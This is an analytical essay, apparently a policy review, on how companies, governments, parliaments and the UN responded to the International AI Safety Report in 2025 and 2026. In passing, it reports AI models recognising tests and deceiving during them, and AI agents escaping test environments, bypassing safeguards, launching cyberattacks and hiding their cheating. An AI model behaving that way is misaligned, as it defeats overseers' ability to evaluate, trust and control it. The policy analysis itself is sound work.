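Companies also show little sign of checking whether their precautions work. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* examined reports from twenty organisations in a voluntary scheme launched in February 2025. The OECD presents the scheme as part of a cultural shift towards openness, but also found that participants identify and evaluate risks in very different ways. Bengio and colleagues draw a more negative point from the same analysis, that few participants disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether the controls they described matched what happened in practice.

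These organisations had volunteered to describe their practices, so companies in general probably do no better. The OECD has since revised the questionnaire to attract more participants, as it explains in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. That should produce more reports, but describing a control still won't be the same as testing it.

### The biological-weapons precautions of 2025

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added protections to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. The models included Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. According to Bengio and colleagues, the companies reported tighter security, more controls on use and real-time monitoring.

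Each of the three companies acted because it could not show that its model was safe, without first having to show that it was dangerous. This is a sensible way to handle the dilemma when precautions impose little burden, and these still allowed the companies to release their models. But it is unclear how much the precautions achieved. Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 edition that it is still hard to tell how much the difficulty of obtaining materials and equipment limits attackers. If it stops nearly all of them, the new protections prevented very little. Otherwise, a great deal depends on filters and monitoring, and it is uncertain how often these fail against determined attackers.

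All three companies relied on internal tests and decided for themselves what the results required. An outsider would need to see the tests, the standard and the results to know whether the companies would decide the same way next time, perhaps with a competitor about to release a similar model.

Tests that are too weak to prove a model safe can still provide good reason not to release it. Some models recognise when they are being tested, so a good result is weak evidence of safety, but deception during a test is harder to dismiss.

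## How governments responded

In a foreword to the January 2025 edition, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, and Clara Chappaz, then France's minister for AI, called the report a "global reference point" for leaders and argued that people will not adopt AI unless it is safe. They acknowledged that experts still disagree about where AI is heading. They did not mention technical safeguards, and they committed their governments to little beyond continuing to work together on the science.

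The UK government issued a press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, on the day of the report's publication. In it, Kyle said that safety "must be baked in from the outset" and that the report would help decision-makers seize AI's opportunities. Chappaz wanted the work to continue in the long term.

The same day, Kyle (2025) sent a copy to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee. His letter begins with the government's plan to use AI for economic growth, then describes the report as an evidence base that makes no policy recommendations. The only action Kyle promises is to put copies in the libraries of both Houses.

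The report recommends no policies, so a minister can easily praise it without accepting or rejecting any. Neither Kyle nor Chappaz named a decision that the report would change.

### The Paris summit

France invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries to the summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, whereas Britain had capped attendance at the Bletchley Park summit at 100. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a deliberate move away from safety and towards investment and the adoption of AI.

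The report had an official place at the Paris summit. The Australian government's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* lists it under a "Trust in AI" track, together with the international network of AI safety institutes and the safety commitments companies had made in Seoul. But according to CSIS, safety had almost disappeared from the summit's official documents, and leaders played it down in their speeches. Bengio was instead constantly present at the side events. Many companies had kept their Seoul promise to write a safety framework, but none presented one in Paris, where they showed new products instead.

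Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the final declaration, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Knott points out in *Paris AI Summit summary*, a set of slides from Victoria University of Wellington, that the declaration contains nothing concrete about AI risks and does not mention the report. Only fifteen months earlier, at Bletchley, governments had agreed to support the report.

The United States and Britain were the best-known countries that did not sign the declaration, and their reasons differed. A British spokesperson complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. In Newsday (2025), a spokesman insisted that the decision was about Britain's national interest, not the United States. The Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to diversity and the environment. Neither country's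 stated objection concerned the report, and Britain continued to run the report's secretariat.

JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) reports that he warned too much regulation could cripple the industry. His targets included the EU's Digital Services Act and its data protection law. Neither is mainly about whether AI models are safe, so a government could have shared his view of those laws and still taken the report's findings seriously.

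### The United States and the 2026 edition

Saif M. Khan of the U.S. Department of Commerce sat on the advisory panel for the January 2025 edition. Although the edition came out nine days after Donald Trump took office, the writing ended in December 2024, so Khan's participation reflects the Biden administration's policy.

The 2026 edition lists nominees from 29 countries, the same ones as the year before minus the United States. Bengio said at the time that the US had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. Since no government has to approve the text, he presumably meant that the US did not want to appear among the report's supporters.

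The Commerce Department did not respond when a journalist asked about the decision, so the reason can only be inferred. American officials may have objected to something in the text, or the administration may have been avoiding international projects like this one. It had recently left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement.

American officials' statements elsewhere fit the second explanation better. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that, two weeks after the edition appeared, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg of the State Department, who in June urged governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity".

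But neither Kratsios nor Helberg was talking about the report, which does not set any rules. An administration that objected to producing the report at all would have had little reason to comment on drafts. Officials may have changed their minds late, or disliked how the writers handled their comments.

The practical loss was small. Researchers at MIT, Stanford and Princeton still helped write the 2026 edition, and Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it. The political loss was larger, because most of the companies whose safeguards the report assesses are American and the US government has the most direct authority over them.

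In September 2026, Trump was still resisting new controls and called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts his position even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping. By the end of November, though, the British prime minister was attributing the word "guardrails" to Trump.

### China, India and the EU

China, India and the EU all kept their seats on the panel. China had also signed the Paris declaration. The state-owned newspaper China Daily covered the 2026 edition and highlighted its passages on China's AI Safety Governance Framework and on voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies. This coverage suggests that Beijing is comfortable with the report, at least where it describes Chinese policy, but it is not an official response to the findings on safeguards.

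India hosted the February 2026 summit, and its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the edition. He said that the world's frameworks for managing AI risk are still immature, with "limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps", and that countries must address these gaps alongside innovation. He also tied safety to fair access to computing power and data for poorer countries.

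Vaishnaw's remark appears to be the closest any government has come to addressing the finding that the field has few shared metrics for safeguards. He did not say who should develop the missing benchmarks or what they should measure. In the foreword next to his, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called the report an "essential tool" for policymakers but did not mention measurement.

Narayan and Bengio also both commented in PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Bengio called the gap between the pace of AI and the ability to put effective safeguards in place "a critical challenge". Narayan welcomed the evidence base and spoke mostly of trust and better public services. Britain does more to measure safeguards than its ministers' statements suggest, since its AI Security Institute tests them and has published principles for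 doing so.

The EU made its clearest statement on scientific evidence at a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the European Commission's Roberto Viola argued that governments need independent science they can trust as a starting point, and warned against a race to the bottom. The United States sent a White House adviser, who emphasized adoption and economic growth. The meeting was about a different body's work, though Viola's argument would also support the International AI Safety Report.

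### British proposals on verification and proof of safety

The most detailed British proposals so far have come from Parliament. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety and makes recommendations on each. One gap is the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims. Another is that developers do not have to provide evidence of safety before they release a model.

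The committee's reasoning starts with the AI Security Institute, which is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. A company can decline to give the institute a new model before release, and it can keep an incident to itself. If the institute and the company draw different conclusions from their tests, nobody has the power to make the company act. The committee therefore also lists the lack of legal powers to access models and halt their deployment.

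In September, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited four American companies to give evidence. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists possible questions, including whether a company should decide for itself if a model needs independent testing, and whether companies would accept a duty to report when someone gets around their safeguards.

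These proposals address problems that Bengio and colleagues also describe, but they may not have come from the report. The committee's summary does not mention the report and draws attention to recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and bypassed safeguards. Concern about those incidents alone could have led the committee to the same conclusions.

Independent verification would address only part of the measurement problem. It would make it harder for a company to choose flattering tests or leave out bad results, but an independent tester has the same imperfect benchmarks as everyone else and may have less time and computing power than the developer. A duty to supply evidence of safety before release would also require somebody to decide what counts as enough. The committee recognises a similar difficulty, since the first gap on its list is the lack of agreed definitions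 of acceptable harm and thresholds for risk.

The committee notes that companies based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. It is now gathering evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which it hopes Britain can help secure during its G20 presidency in 2027.

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, took up some of these ideas before a committee of senior MPs on 30 November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives the main message that humans must always keep control of AI. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) provides a transcript. Burnham set out four principles: human control, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and using AI for good. For verification, he suggested that outside experts might work inside the companies.

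Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator had published about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. If so, experts would need both access and the right to publish what they found.

Burnham attributed his change of position to talks with companies and other leaders and to a letter from the AI Security Institute. In the letter, the institute warned, with considerable uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The institute also houses the report's secretariat, so the report may have influenced him indirectly. But Burnham's principles are a starting point for negotiation and do not specify how to measure whether a developer is managing risks effectively.

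### The UN panel's preliminary report

The UN's scientific panel reaches governments more directly than the International AI Safety Report does. It has 40 members from all five UN regions, and its reports feed into the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where Viola spoke. The panel published its preliminary report five days before the first dialogue, and its next report is due to inform the second, in New York in May 2027. It assesses AI's opportunities as well as its risks. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of their report partly to avoid duplicating the panel's work.

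The central warning about safeguards in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is that current ones cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. This sounds more pessimistic than the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which found that attacks on safeguards had become harder, although many still succeed. Both could be true if safeguards are improving more slowly than capabilities. But comparing the two rates requires measuring both, and benchmarks for capabilities are far better established than those for safeguards.

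The panel also presents its own version of the evidence dilemma. Its agreement with the report adds less support than it seems to, because Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel.

### Bengio's advocacy in his own name

Bengio had warned publicly about extreme risks from AI before he became chair, but over 2026 he went from general hopes for cooperation to specific demands.

In an interview with Transformer for the launch of the February edition (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026), Bengio said that the slow progress in managing risks had put the ball "in the hands of the policymakers", but he left it to them to decide what to do. He took care to speak only as a researcher when he argued that countries had a rational interest in an international agreement, as they had with nuclear weapons. When asked whether anyone would solve the problem of controlling very advanced AI in time, he said he did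 not know.

By 23 September, Bengio was asking for specific laws. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he described AI agents that had escaped containment, launched cyberattacks and hidden their cheating. He argued that governments should license the most advanced AI, as they do medicines and aircraft, and require developers to carry liability insurance. He also said developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe before training it and again before deploying it.

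That last demand is hard to reconcile with Bengio's own report, which found no technique that comes close to guaranteeing safety. If regulators took "demonstrate" literally, they might have to block every new frontier model until the science improved. Bengio may think they should. If he would accept less than proof, regulators would have to agree on how much evidence is enough, and they would need shared measures that the field still lacks.

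Bengio's advocacy also gives critics an obvious way to attack the report. As chair, he appoints the writers and has the final say on wording, so a government that opposes licensing could dismiss the whole document as a campaigner's work. He also directs research at LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop safer AI, and he used the speech to call for work on AI that is "safe by design".

Bias is better judged by whether the text favours his conclusions, and there is some evidence that it does not do so consistently. The 2026 edition warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, which is unhelpful to anyone campaigning for a licensing system. Its contributors also include Narayanan and Kapoor, who have argued publicly against restricting the release of models.
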